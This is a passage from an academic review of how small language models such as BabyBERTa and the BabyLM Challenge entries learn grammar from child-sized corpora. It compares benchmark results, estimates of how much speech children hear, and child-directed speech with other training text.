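In 2005, Reali and Christiansen, in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, used the second kind of knowledge to challenge the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Their simplest model knew only how often one word follows another. They trained it on 10,705 utterances to children between 13 and 21 months old, which included no yes/no questions with a clause describing the subject. The model then compared pairs like these:

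- Is the lady who is there eating?
- Is the lady who there is eating?

The linear rule produces the ungrammatical question. The model scored the grammatical question better in 96 of 100 pairs, and Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to tell the two apart.

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment with a slightly smaller version of the corpus and 100 new pairs. Their model got 87 right, and they traced how it did so. Two matched questions share most of their word pairs, so only three in each can affect the choice. For one example, the model's probabilities, multiplied by 100,000, were:

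| Question | First differing pair | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the little boy who is crying hurt? | *who is*: 134.84 | *is crying*: 0.04 | *crying hurt*: 0.03 |
| Is the little boy who crying is hurt? | *who crying*: 0.04 | *crying is*: 7.18 | *is hurt*: 0.03 |

The model multiplies the probabilities in each row. The values 0.04 and 0.03 appear in both rows and cancel, because the model estimates the probability of an unseen word pair from the frequency of its second word alone. That leaves 134.84 for the grammatical question and 7.18 for the ungrammatical one, which makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable. Every grammatical question in the test contained *who is* or *that is*, and these two pairs accounted for 80 of the 87 correct choices.

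The training corpus contained *who is* 12 times and *that is* 23 times, but never in a clause describing a noun. They came from questions like "Who is in there?" and statements like "That is a rose". The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words for different purposes. Kam and colleagues then changed the materials to see how far the success extended:

| Test | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
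|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original test | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| *Who* and *that* marked as separate words when they introduce a describing clause | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| *The* used in place of *who* and *that* in those clauses | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Clauses in which the noun is the object, like "the boy that the dog is chasing" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Questions formed with *do* | 49% | 51% | 0% |
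| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

In Finnish, Hebrew and Yoruba, the words that introduce such clauses sound like no other word, so children learning those languages would not have the clue that helped in English. The experiments show that the model had not found the rule for forming questions, but indirect evidence could still help a more capable learner, which could use clues that neighbouring words do not provide.

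### Passing BLiMP and Zorro without grammar

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues asked whether the larger tests have similar weaknesses. They trained two simple models on the same 5 million words as BabyBERTa. One used sequences of up to five words, and the other used sequences of up to five parts of speech, such as noun or verb.

| | BabyBERTa | Word sequences | Part-of-speech sequences | Hand-written rules |
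|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zorro | 78.9% | 63.4% | 57.6% | 94.0% |
| BLiMP | 60.7% | 50.7% | 37.9% | 84.4% |

BabyBERTa did better on average, but at least one of the simple models beat it on 11 of Zorro's 23 pair types and 23 of BLiMP's 67.

The researchers wrote the rules in the last column themselves, one for each pair type, without referring to phrase structure. Choosing the sentence whose third-last word is *the*, counting the question mark as a word, solves every adjunct-island pair in Zorro. For example, it picks "What did Robert eat while facing the kiss?" over "What did Robert eat the kiss while facing?" Rules like this solved 14 of Zorro's pair types perfectly. In some of BLiMP's types, only one noun comes before *himself* or *herself*, so a learner never has to work out which noun the pronoun refers to.

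The researchers could see the answers when they wrote these rules, and they do not claim that language models use the rules. Nothing would lead a model trained only on speech to children to check for *the* near the end of a sentence. But the rules show that a learner could pass the tests without grammatical knowledge, so a pass is weaker evidence of competence. The simple models are stronger evidence about BabyBERTa because they learned from the same text. Where they match its score, that score is no evidence that BabyBERTa has learned more than they have.

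BLiMP is less vulnerable than Zorro to models that rely on word sequences. On average, models that learned word sequences from speech to children scored no better than chance on BLiMP, and even a similar model that Warstadt and colleagues trained on 3.1 billion words of news scored only 61.2%.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend testing models on sentences that linguists published as evidence for theories. Their collection has 519 sentence types from a linguistics journal and a syntax textbook, with eight sentences of each type. People rated every sentence individually, so the ratings can be compared both within and between pairs. They rated "John tried to win" far above "John tried himself to win". But they saw almost no difference between "Sarah counted the change accurately" and "Sarah accurately counted the change", although the original author had marked the second as bad.

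All the models scored further below people on 2,391 pairs from this collection than they did on BLiMP. A model using three-word sequences, trained on 100 million words of British English, did as well as the BabyBERTa models when its scores were corrected for sentence length and word frequency. The neural models' scores also varied more than people's ratings among sentences of the same type.

Hu and colleagues object that the sentences in many of these pairs differ in meaning. One pair sets a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck beside "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". A model may fail such a pair because one sentence's meaning is much more likely than the other's, so the low scores may underestimate what the models have learned. If meaning decides many of the pairs, the simple model and BabyBERTa could also get similar scores despite having quite different grammatical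 knowledge.

### What an average conceals

BabyBERTa is not the only model whose average hides scores at chance on structures that matter to the debate. Among the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested was an LSTM trained on 83 million tokens of Wikipedia, an amount of text that a child might plausibly hear:

| | BLiMP overall | Agreement of *himself* and similar words | Words like *ever* | Islands |
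|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.8% | 91.7% | 51.7% | 46.6% |
| GPT-2 | 81.5% | 99.6% | 78.9% | 70.6% |
| One person | 88.6% | 97.5% | 88.1% | 84.9% |

BabyBERTa's uneven results on Zorro look different beside those of the simple models:

| Zorro pair type | BabyBERTa | Word sequences | Part-of-speech sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands formed by phrases joined with *and* | 97.1% | 43.4% | 55.6% |
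| Case | 94.7% | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Binding | 89.4% | 45.9% | 3.6% |
| Adjunct islands | 56.2% | 66.1% | 58.8% |
| Ellipsis | 55.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% |
| Gender agreement | 51.8% | 49.2% | 2.0% |

The results on binding and on islands with *and* are the most impressive, because five-word sequences were no help there. The nearly identical result on case is much less impressive, because both simple models did better. Gender agreement requires a learner to know which names are usually male or female, so failure may reflect missing vocabulary more than missing grammar.

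Comparing some of BLiMP's pair types with each other is also informative. The correct word is *what* in "Brett knew what many waiters find", which has a gap after *find*, and *that* in "Brett knew that many waiters find coins", which has no gap. BabyBERTa chose correctly in 91% of pairs without a gap but only 29% of those with one. When the dependency was longer, it scored 92% and 15%, respectively. A model that simply preferred *that* to *what* would produce this pattern without connecting either word to the missing object. Warstadt and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own models and warned against treating a good result on one pair type as proof of human-like knowledge.

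### Stricter tests

A learner can easily pass a two-way choice for the wrong reason, because it needs only one clue that happens to favour the right sentence. A stricter test offers several wrong answers, each produced by a different rule. The six-way test by Yedetore and colleagues does this for yes/no questions, and models that did well on Zorro mostly failed it. The four-way design that Wilcox and colleagues used for questions with *what* has a similar advantage, because a model cannot pass it with a fixed preference for one word. Warstadt and colleagues recommend designs of this kind for islands, where a single pair cannot show whether the model has learned the constraint or is just responding to how unusual the sentence is.

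Researchers can also train a model on examples that fit two rules, then test which rule it follows. In the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, one rule is superficial, such as whether *the* comes before *a*, and the other is grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in *-ing*. Bazin and colleagues report that most entries in the first BabyLM Challenge followed superficial rules, including the winner among models trained on 10 million words. The winner among models trained on 100 million words only weakly preferred grammatical rules.

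Word frequency also needs tighter control. Huebner and colleagues matched the frequency of Zorro's words across their training texts, but one sentence in a pair can still have more common words than the other. When a pair contrasts *eat* with *force*, a model may choose the right sentence because *eat* is more common. Their baseline, which always picks the sentence with the more frequent words, shows where frequency alone is enough to choose correctly.

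The scoring method can also affect results, as it did for BabyBERTa. If *are numerous* is much more common than *is numerous*, a model could give "The cats are numerous" a higher total probability than "The cats is numerous" even if it gave *is* a higher probability than *are* after "The cats". Comparing only the verbs' probabilities avoids this problem. Warstadt and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar average scores, but one transformer scored much worse on agreement when they used whole sentences.

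A model might pass all these tests in an unexpected way, so researchers also examine its internal workings. They can train a small classifier to predict a grammatical property, such as how deeply phrases are nested, from the model's numerical representation of a sentence. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Warstadt and colleagues caution that when a classifier is trained to recognise acceptable sentences, nobody can separate what the language model had already learned from what the classifier learned in training. A more direct method is to alter the representation and check whether the model's predictions change as the grammatical rule requires.

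According to a 2021 review by Linzen and Baroni, which Huebner and colleagues cite, language models use a mixture of syntactic features and shallower shortcuts. But Millière and Rathkopf argue against dismissing a model's strategy as incompetent just because people do not use it. The existence proof requires a strategy that gives the right answer wherever the rule applies. BabyBERTa's apparent preference for *that* does not meet this requirement because it gives the wrong answer when the object is missing.

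## How much language children hear and how much the models are given

A model's success on a grammar test is relevant to children's learning only if the model had no more language to learn from than a child has. Researchers usually check this by comparing the number of words in the training corpus with an estimate of the number a child hears. This comparison is rough, because estimates for children differ as much as tenfold, and a model that reads its corpus ten times gets far more practice than the corpus size suggests.

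### Estimates for children

Nobody has recorded everything a child hears in five years, so every estimate scales up a sample. Hart and Risley, whose figures Pullum and Scholz used, visited 42 American families for an hour a month until the children were three. They transcribed the talk and multiplied the words per hour by a child's waking hours. The average came to about 10 million words by age three in families on welfare and about 33 million in professional families. At the same pace, a child would hear roughly 15 to 55 million words by age five. With 14 waking hours a day, an error of 200 words in the hourly count changes the five-year total by 5 million words, and parents may well talk more than usual while a researcher is recording them.

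Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, instead had children wear a small recorder all day and used software to estimate how many words adults spoke nearby. The results imply that children hear about 10 to 35 million words by age five. Whole-day recordings include the quiet stretches that an hour's visit may miss. But the software estimates the number of words from the sound without recognising them, and it doesn't distinguish speech to the child, such as a bedtime story, from speech the child overhears, such as a parent's phone call.

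Drawing on earlier measurements, Frank (2023) estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* that children hear 6 to 60 million words by age five. Bazin and colleagues use about 50 million, which is near the top of Frank's range and Hart and Risley's, and well above Gilkerson's.

Most of these figures come from American families, and communities differ a good deal. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*, Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues (2019) studied the Tsimane of Bolivia by noting what people were doing at sampled moments of the day. People seldom spoke directly to young children. This result is a share of time, which does not convert directly into words, and it excludes the talk that Tsimane children overhear. Including overheard talk can change an estimate as much as changing the recording method does. Bazin and colleagues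 cite evidence that overheard talk has little effect on children learning English, but that evidence is mostly about vocabulary, not grammar.

### Converting a corpus into years of childhood

Because the estimates differ so much, researchers can describe the same corpus in very different ways. Ziv and colleagues assumed that a child hears 30,000 words a day, so the 8.6 million words of CHILDES that they trained their smallest models on equal about nine and a half months of input. Yedetore and colleagues, who built that corpus, compared it with the 10 to 33 million words that children hear by age three. For a child at the low end, it is more than two and a half years of input. Both descriptions are correct, because 30,000 words a day is the top of Hart and Risley's range and 10 million words by age three is the bottom.

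The table makes the same conversion for each estimate, assuming that children hear language at an even rate for five years and beyond.

| Estimate | Words by age five | Words a day | Time to hear 8.6 million words | Time to hear 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Risley, low | 15 million | 8,200 | 2.9 years | 33 years |
| Hart and Risley, high | 55 million | 30,100 | 9 months | 9 years |
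| Gilkerson and colleagues, low | 10 million | 5,500 | 4.3 years | 50 years |
| Gilkerson and colleagues, high | 35 million | 19,200 | 15 months | 14 years |
| Frank, low | 6 million | 3,300 | 7.2 years | 83 years |
| Frank, high | 60 million | 32,900 | 9 months | 8 years |

The BabyLM Challenge's larger limit of 100 million words exceeds every estimate of what a child hears by age five. A model's success with that much text is therefore little evidence of how five-year-olds learned their grammar, though it may be evidence about older children. The smaller limit of 10 million words is within Frank's and Gilkerson's ranges and a little below Hart and Risley's.

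### Deciding questions in ten million words

For yes/no questions, the total number of words matters less than the number of sentences that separate the hierarchical rule from the linear one. The counts that Legate and Yang dispute with Pullum and Scholz run from about 0.02% to 0.3% of sentences, so rates of 0.1% and 0.22% are reasonable middle values. With 6.4 words per sentence, the average in BabyBERTa's training text, the calculation for 10 million words is:

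- 10,000,000 ÷ 6.4 = 1,562,500 sentences
- at 0.1%, about 1,560 deciding questions
- at 0.22%, about 3,440 deciding questions

A child who hears 10 million words over five years would hear about one deciding question a day at the lower rate and two at the higher rate. A child who hears 30,000 words a day would hear about five or ten, depending on the rate. These estimates also depend on sentence length. Pullum and Scholz used four words per sentence, which would put 2,500 deciding questions in 10 million words at the lower rate and 5,500 at the higher rate.

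Even at these rates, a learner hears several hundred other sentences for each deciding question. Training a model on ten passes through the corpus repeats each of the 1,560 questions ten times, for 15,600 presentations in all, but adds no new questions.

### Reading the same words ten times

Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on ten passes through a corpus of 5 million words. The total, about 50 million words, is close to what a child in a talkative family hears by age five, although nine-tenths of it was repetition. The current BabyLM rules allow ten passes through 100 million words, for a total of a billion. At 30,000 words a day, hearing that many would take 91 years.

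The main argument for treating repetition as human-like is that people can learn from a sentence after they have heard it. The organisers of the 2024 challenge made this argument when they set no limit on epochs, writing that "humans have a memory of linguistic experience" which they can keep learning from. Children also hear the same stories, songs and daily phrases again and again. For a masked model, the passes also differ, because the program usually hides different words each time.

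Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no justification for this idea, which makes large assumptions about how children acquire syntax. A child hears most sentences once, and people tend to forget the exact wording of a sentence soon after understanding it. A model sees every sentence again word for word, so rereading lets it compare sentences whose wording a child would have forgotten.

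The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is partly about whether the input contains enough information, and repetition adds none. If a model learns a rule by reading 10 million words ten times, the information was in those 10 million words. But a child would have to learn the rule from hearing them once and from whatever they remember afterward. Repetition therefore makes a model's success weaker evidence about children and its failure stronger evidence, since the model had more chances than a child to notice the rule.

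In the 2024 challenge, models that made more passes through the text scored higher, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). For 2025 the organisers changed their position and limited total exposure, counting repeats, to 100 million words in the 10-million-word category and a billion in the others, which usually allows ten passes. They accepted that memories might have some effect on learning but considered dozens or hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child. They also wanted to reduce the advantage of research groups with more computers. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the limit for 2026. The organisers did not limit computation itself, partly because some estimates suggest that the entries use no more of it than a child's brain does.

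More repetition does not always help. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained standard next-word transformers for extra epochs to match the computation their own design used. The extra epochs lowered scores with both 10 million and 100 million words. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese contest with no limit on epochs. The overall winner went through about 93 million words 60 times in training, or 5.6 billion words in total. Its lead came mainly from a test of Chinese characters, for which the team had added facts about characters to the training text. Three other ranked models beat its score on language understanding and three more came within a point of it, so the contest does not clearly show that 60 epochs produced a better grasp of the language.

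A word count can also leave out indirect help. The 2026 BabyLM rules let a team use a second language model to write training text or to give feedback on what the new model writes. The second model's text counts towards the word limit, but its own training data, which may be trillions of words, does not. The rules forbid giving the new model access to the second model's internal workings or its probabilities for each word. A large model can still pass on what it has learned about English by writing unusually clear examples, so a corpus that includes them is a poor stand-in for what a child happens to hear.

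### The BabyLM Challenge from 2023 to 2026

Organisers of the BabyLM Challenge supply a corpus for each category, though teams may replace some or all of it with other text. The 2026 version of the larger corpus contains these sources:

| Source | Million words |
|---|---|
| CHILDES | 28.4 |
| Children's stories from Project Gutenberg | 25.5 |
| Film and television subtitles | 21.8 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 15.3 |
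| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 7.6 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.2 |

About 58% of the words are speech or scripted dialogue, and 28% come from CHILDES. The organisers removed toxic and hateful text for 2026, after researchers found more of it in the earlier corpus than in the text used for larger models such as BERT.

The organisers added a category for training with images in 2024 and one for training with feedback from a teacher model in 2025. Choshen and colleagues merged both into the main categories for 2026 because few teams had entered them. No entry trained with feedback had done better than the entries in the main 100-million-word category, and no entry trained with images had beaten the organisers' image-trained baselines. Choshen and colleagues also added a multilingual category for English, Dutch and Chinese. The amount of content in a word differs between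 languages, so the organisers adjust this category's word counts for the storage each language needs to express the same content.

The grammar scores below are from BLiMP, on which a typical person scores 89%. Bazin and colleagues reported the original winners' scores, and Gülbahar and colleagues reported the scores for the 2025 GPT-BERT baseline and RecursiveGPT.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words | Limit on epochs |
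|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% | None |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% | None |
| GPT-BERT, 2025 baseline | 72% | 79% | Ten |
| Winners on language tasks, 2025 | 71% | 77% | Ten |
| RecursiveGPT, 2026 | 72% | 81% | Ten |

GPT-BERT is a language model trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Bazin and colleagues give its score after training on 10 million words as 81% in one place and 71% in another. The lower figure is probably for the version the organisers trained as a 2025 baseline, which stayed within the new limit. That version scored about nine points below the original at 10 million words and seven points below it at 100 million.

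Fewer epochs must account for some of that difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the training text also differed. Only a third of the original's text came from the BabyLM corpus, and the rest was educational web pages and textbook-style material that a language model had written. The 2025 baseline used the standard corpus alone. A fair test of repetition would change only the number of epochs.

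The score at 100 million words is also less impressive than it looks, because BLiMP probably can't distinguish well between good models. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which was trained on trillions of words. BLiMP may also contain sentence pairs that a model wouldn't judge as intended, however much text it was trained on.

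*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of the leading entries in the smaller category of the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026, shortly before the annual workshop in October. Their BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%, so they had not recovered to the 2024 level. The entry with the highest overall score, developed by an automated research system, reached only 68% on BLiMP.

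The overall score averages nine measures, one of which is BLiMP. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the others, which include tests of everyday knowledge, of tracking objects as they move, and of whether models learn words in the same order as children. Teams that aim for a high average may accept a lower grammar score for gains on other measures. The leaderboard is therefore a better guide to what teams achieved under the rules than to the best grammar score possible with 10 million words.

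### How scores rise with more text

To see what additional words contribute, researchers train models of the same type on corpora of different sizes. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021) did this in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, using versions of RoBERTa that had read Wikipedia articles and self-published books. Bazin and colleagues give the BLiMP scores:

| Training text | BLiMP score | Share of the distance from chance to a typical person |
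|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 59% | 23% |
| 10 million words | 73% | 60% |
| 100 million words | 80% | 78% |

The last column shows how much of the distance from 50% to a typical person's 88.6% the models covered. They covered more than half of it within the first 10 million words. Going from 10 million to 100 million words added half as many points as going from 1 million to 10 million. Piantadosi stresses these early gains.

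The remaining errors are harder to remove. Going from 10 million to 100 million words cut the error rate by about a quarter, from 27% to 20%. If every further tenfold increase removed another quarter, the models would need about 10 billion words to make as few errors as a typical person. This extrapolates from only two points, but it shows how a model can learn most of what BLiMP tests from a child-sized corpus and still need hundreds of times more text to match people.

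Gülbahar and colleagues found a similar pattern with next-word models. Their best standard transformers scored about 70% with 10 million words and 80% with 100 million. The best model size also changed with the amount of text. On average across three tests, the best model had about 29 million parameters with 10 million words and 1.2 billion with 100 million words. Larger models kept getting better at predicting their training text even after their test scores had stopped rising or begun to fall. Two studies using the same number of words may therefore reach different conclusions because one used a model of unsuitable size.

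A model's abilities can improve at different times, even while its average score rises. Charpentier and colleagues scored models at intervals during training, and the BLiMP scores rose as the models trained on more text. The researchers also compared the models' preferences with people's on past tenses of invented verbs, such as whether *veed* should become *veeded* or *ved*. On this test, the models made no progress over roughly the first 10 to 50 million words, counting repeats, and then began to improve.

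A model can also learn to represent a grammatical feature without relying on it. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the Mixed Signals Generalization Set to study this in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They trained RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. Even the models trained on little text could learn to recognise grammatical features when a task clearly called for them. But when a superficial feature explained the examples equally well, the models trained on less text tended to use it instead. Only RoBERTa-base preferred the grammatical feature with some regularity.

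The 2023 BabyLM winner fits this pattern. On a scale from −1 (always superficial) to 1 (always grammatical), it scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million.

This matters for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument because the hierarchical and linear rules also fit most of the same sentences. A model may have learned enough about phrases to pass many minimal pairs and still use word order when either rule fits. If the preference for grammatical features comes only after billions of words, children do not hear enough to acquire it the way these models do. However, the test does not involve yes/no questions, and some of its grammatical features have little to do with phrase structure. It shows that these models are slow to develop a general preference for grammar, but not how much text they need to learn any particular rule.

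### What the number of words can explain

Differences in the amount of training text explain much of the gap in average grammar scores between small and large models. They don't explain the gap between small models and children, since most estimates say a five-year-old has heard between 10 and 50 million words, and models trained on 100 million words still do worse than people. More text also doesn't fix some specific failures, notably on yes/no questions.

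The number of words also does not determine what a model will learn. GPT-2 scored 66% on BLiMP with 10 million words and 75% with 100 million, while ELC-BERT scored 80% with only 10 million. Here, the choice of model and training method, including the number of epochs, made more difference than ten times as much text. A model's failure at a given corpus size may therefore show only that this type of model needs more text than another.

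A tenfold increase in training words raised the scores of Zhang and colleagues' models by 7 to 14 points. If children depended on volume as these models do, a child who had heard 6 million words by age five should be far behind one who had heard 60 million. Hart and Risley found that children who heard more speech had larger vocabularies, but children in quiet homes also learn the grammar of their language, as do Tsimane children. They might learn some rules later than other children. Researchers would have to test the grammar of children whose input they had measured to find out. If the children who hear least learn the same rules at about the same age, 10 million words is enough for a child, and a model that fails after reading that many does not fail for lack of words alone.

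## Whether child-directed speech teaches grammar better than other text

Many researchers have assumed that the unusual way adults talk to small children makes grammar easier to learn, which may be why children need fewer words than models. To test this, researchers train one copy of a model on child-directed speech and another on other text, then compare their scores on grammar tests.

### What is unusual about speech to children

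Huebner and colleagues trained BabyBERTa on three kinds of text, including news articles that professional writers had simplified for schoolchildren:

| Corpus | Sentences | Words per sentence | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 723,524 | 6.4 | 42% |
| Simplified news | 442,571 | 16.0 | 1% |
| Wikipedia | 525,917 | 24.8 | Under 1% |

Speech to children is also repetitive. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, compared 4.3 million words of it with the same amount of Wikipedia text. They counted roughly 20,000 different words in the speech and more than 110,000 in Wikipedia. The number of different three-word sequences was 28% of the total number of sequences in the speech and 68% in Wikipedia.

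Some features of child-directed speech could help a learner with grammar. Its sentences are short, so the subject is usually close to its verb. Repeated frames like "Where's the …?" have one slot that changes, which may help a learner work out which words are nouns. The many simple questions are also indirect evidence about how English forms more complicated ones.

The same features could also deprive a learner of useful evidence. A six-word sentence has little room for an embedded clause, but a learner needs sentences with embedded clauses to see whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. A learner that sees few different sentences can also rely on memorizing them. Speech also contains mistakes and false starts, such as "that is trouble with it if you", and Padovani and colleagues note that adults talking to children often leave out the ending that makes a verb agree.

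### BabyBERTa on three kinds of text

BabyBERTa scored 77.2% on Zorro after training on speech to children, 73.0% after Wikipedia and 79.0% after simplified news. Huebner and colleagues gave each model the same number of sentences, so the Wikipedia model saw nearly four times as many words as the speech model but still scored lower. Word frequency is unlikely to explain the gap, because Zorro controls for it. But the highest score came from simplified news, which is written text with almost no questions, so if simplicity helps, the text does not have to be speech or addressed to toddlers.

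The ranking is different on BLiMP, where training on speech to children gave the lowest score, 61.6%, against 64.4% for simplified news and 64.6% for Wikipedia. BLiMP's vocabulary favours Wikipedia, so neither test is a neutral comparison of the three kinds of text.

Huebner and colleagues also asked whether speech to children is a good starting point. They trained BabyBERTa on two corpora one after the other:

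| First corpus | Second corpus | Zorro score |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Simplified news | 80.3% |
| Simplified news | Speech to children | 74.3% |
| Wikipedia | Simplified news | 77.8% |
| Simplified news | Wikipedia | 78.4% |

They concluded that early speech to children prepares a model for harder text. The Wikipedia runs show that finishing with news is not an advantage in itself, but they also suggest that much of the six-point difference comes from the harm of finishing with speech to children. Starting with that speech instead of Wikipedia gained 2.5 points, while finishing with it instead of Wikipedia lost 4.1. A model trained last on very short sentences may lose some of what it learned from longer ones.

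BabyBERTa did better when trained on a mix of the corpora than on any one of them. It scored 83.8% after training on all three kinds of text and 78.9% after training on a similar-sized corpus of only Wikipedia articles.

### Two kinds of model and three languages

Padovani and colleagues tested whether BabyBERTa's advantage from speech to children would hold for other models and languages. They trained a masked model and a next-word model of the same design on between 2.3 and 4.3 million words of English, French and German. They removed the children's own utterances from the data. They tested the models on BLiMP, Zorro and CLAMS, which uses minimal pairs to test subject–verb agreement in several languages.

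| Test | Next-word, speech to children | Next-word, Wikipedia | Masked, speech to children | Masked, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 61% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| Zorro | 76% | 69% | 66% | 67% |
| CLAMS, English | 60% | 71% | 57% | 63% |
| CLAMS, French | 64% | 80% | 59% | 69% |
| CLAMS, German | 69% | 81% | 70% | 75% |

Child-directed speech gave a clear advantage only to the next-word model on Zorro. The results for the masked models need some caution, because the published BabyBERTa model scored 66% on Zorro under Padovani and colleagues' procedure, compared with the original average of about 78%.

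Their scores for each pair type show where the one advantage comes from. Three of Zorro's 23 types account for almost all of it:

| Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical version | Speech to children | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the husband change? | "changes" | 91% | 31% |
| Would William ever keep the movie? | "William would ever" | 65% | 8% |
| My brother moves fast | "moves to" | 86% | 43% |

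On the other 20 types, both models average about 75%. A score of 8% is far below chance, so the Wikipedia model was not choosing at random. Its training text contained hardly any questions, and it strongly favored the word order of a statement.

Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also depended on sentence type. In questions like "Where does the bird go?", the model trained on speech to children chose the right form in 74% of pairs and the Wikipedia model in 57%. In statements where a phrase separates subject and verb, like "The brother by the lion is red", the Wikipedia model scored 83% and the other model 55%. A learner with a single agreement rule based on phrase structure would apply it in both kinds of sentence. Each model did better on the kind its training text contained, which suggests that neither had fully learned the rule.

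### Matching the words to the training text

Unfamiliar words could still put one of the models at a disadvantage. *Daddy* and *daddies* occur 7,028 times in the speech to children and 5 times in the Wikipedia text, while *president* and *presidents* occur 49 and 1,473 times. Padovani and colleagues therefore built a new agreement test, FIT-CLAMS, in four steps:

1. They listed the words that occur in both corpora.
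2. They kept nouns for people or other living things, and verbs in the present tense, if the singular and plural forms both occurred.
3. They sorted these words into ten bands by frequency and chose words from across the range, once using the frequencies in speech to children and once using those in Wikipedia.
4. They put the words into sentence templates, keeping the verb the same within each pair and changing the subject.

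One pair contrasts "The farmer next to the guards arrives" with "The farmers next to the guards arrives". The researchers compared only the probability of *arrives*, so the frequency of the verb form could not favour either sentence. They ran the test on the next-word models:

| Training text | Source of test words | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | Speech to children | 63% | 78% | 73% |
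| Speech to children | Wikipedia | 63% | 67% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | Speech to children | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 75% | 88% | 82% |

The Wikipedia models did better in every language, even on words chosen to suit the other models. This is the best-controlled evidence against a general advantage for speech to children, but it covers only agreement and uses at most ten main nouns and ten main verbs from each corpus. Padovani and colleagues suspect that varied text forces a model to find general patterns because it is harder to memorise than repetitive text. Consistent with this, models whose preferences followed word frequency more closely tended to score lower, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could be due to chance.

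### Larger corpora and a conflicting result

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared five corpora of about 29 million words each. GPT-2 scored as follows on Zorro:

| Training text | Zorro score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 78.2% |
| CHILDES, including the children's own speech | 78.3% |
| Conversations with children written by GPT-4 | 78.5% |
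| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% |

The mixture did best, as it had for BabyBERTa, and CHILDES did no better than Wikipedia. RoBERTa scored between 58% and 63% after training on each of the four corpora not written by GPT-4, probably because a standard RoBERTa learns poorly from so little text. GPT-2 trained on the CHILDES conversations scored 75.6% when they were ordered from the youngest child to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order. These differences are hardly larger than those between runs. Bazin and colleagues also report that no ordering chosen by hand has consistently helped in the BabyLM Challenge.

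A later study gave the opposite answer to Padovani and colleagues on the same agreement test. Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, trained BabyBERTa on about 2.5 million words of English or French. Here are its scores on CLAMS beside those of Padovani and colleagues' masked models:

| | English, speech to children | English, Wikipedia | French, speech to children | French, Wikipedia |
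|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binyamin and Sulem | 59% | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Padovani and colleagues | 57% | 63% | 59% | 69% |

The two studies agree closely about child-directed speech but disagree about Wikipedia, where Binyamin and Sulem's model scored at chance. The French corpora were about the same size in both studies, so the amount of text cannot explain the disagreement. The model's design, the length of training or the scoring is a more likely cause. When Binyamin and Sulem trained BabyBERTa on half English and half French, the Wikipedia model scored 63% on the English test and the model trained on speech scored 54%. They suggest that Wikipedia's consistent style helps a model carry grammar from one language to another. But the Wikipedia model's score rose from chance to 63% with half as much English, which could also mean that training at this scale is unstable.

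Binyamin and Sulem found a more consistent difference in tests of meaning. Models trained on Wikipedia were generally better than those trained on child-directed speech at answering questions about a passage and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### One child's input, and languages other than English

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts from head-mounted cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families, and trained separate models on each family's speech. GPT-2 scored 55% on the Zorro grammar test when trained on about 142,000 tokens, the average for one family. It scored 58% when trained on the largest family's 726,000 tokens and 67% when trained on all 2.8 million. Drawing the same number of tokens as the largest family's from more families did not reliably raise the score.

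Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained separate models for 16 children, each on exactly 100,000 words from that child's home. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from other homes. About 95% of the advantage came from words missing from the training sample, which probably include names and household terms. Grammar scores hardly differed between children, which fits the idea that homes differ in topics and vocabulary but provide similar evidence about grammar. However, children are estimated to hear 100,000 words in between three days and a month, and models trained on so little score close to chance, so the test could easily miss real differences.

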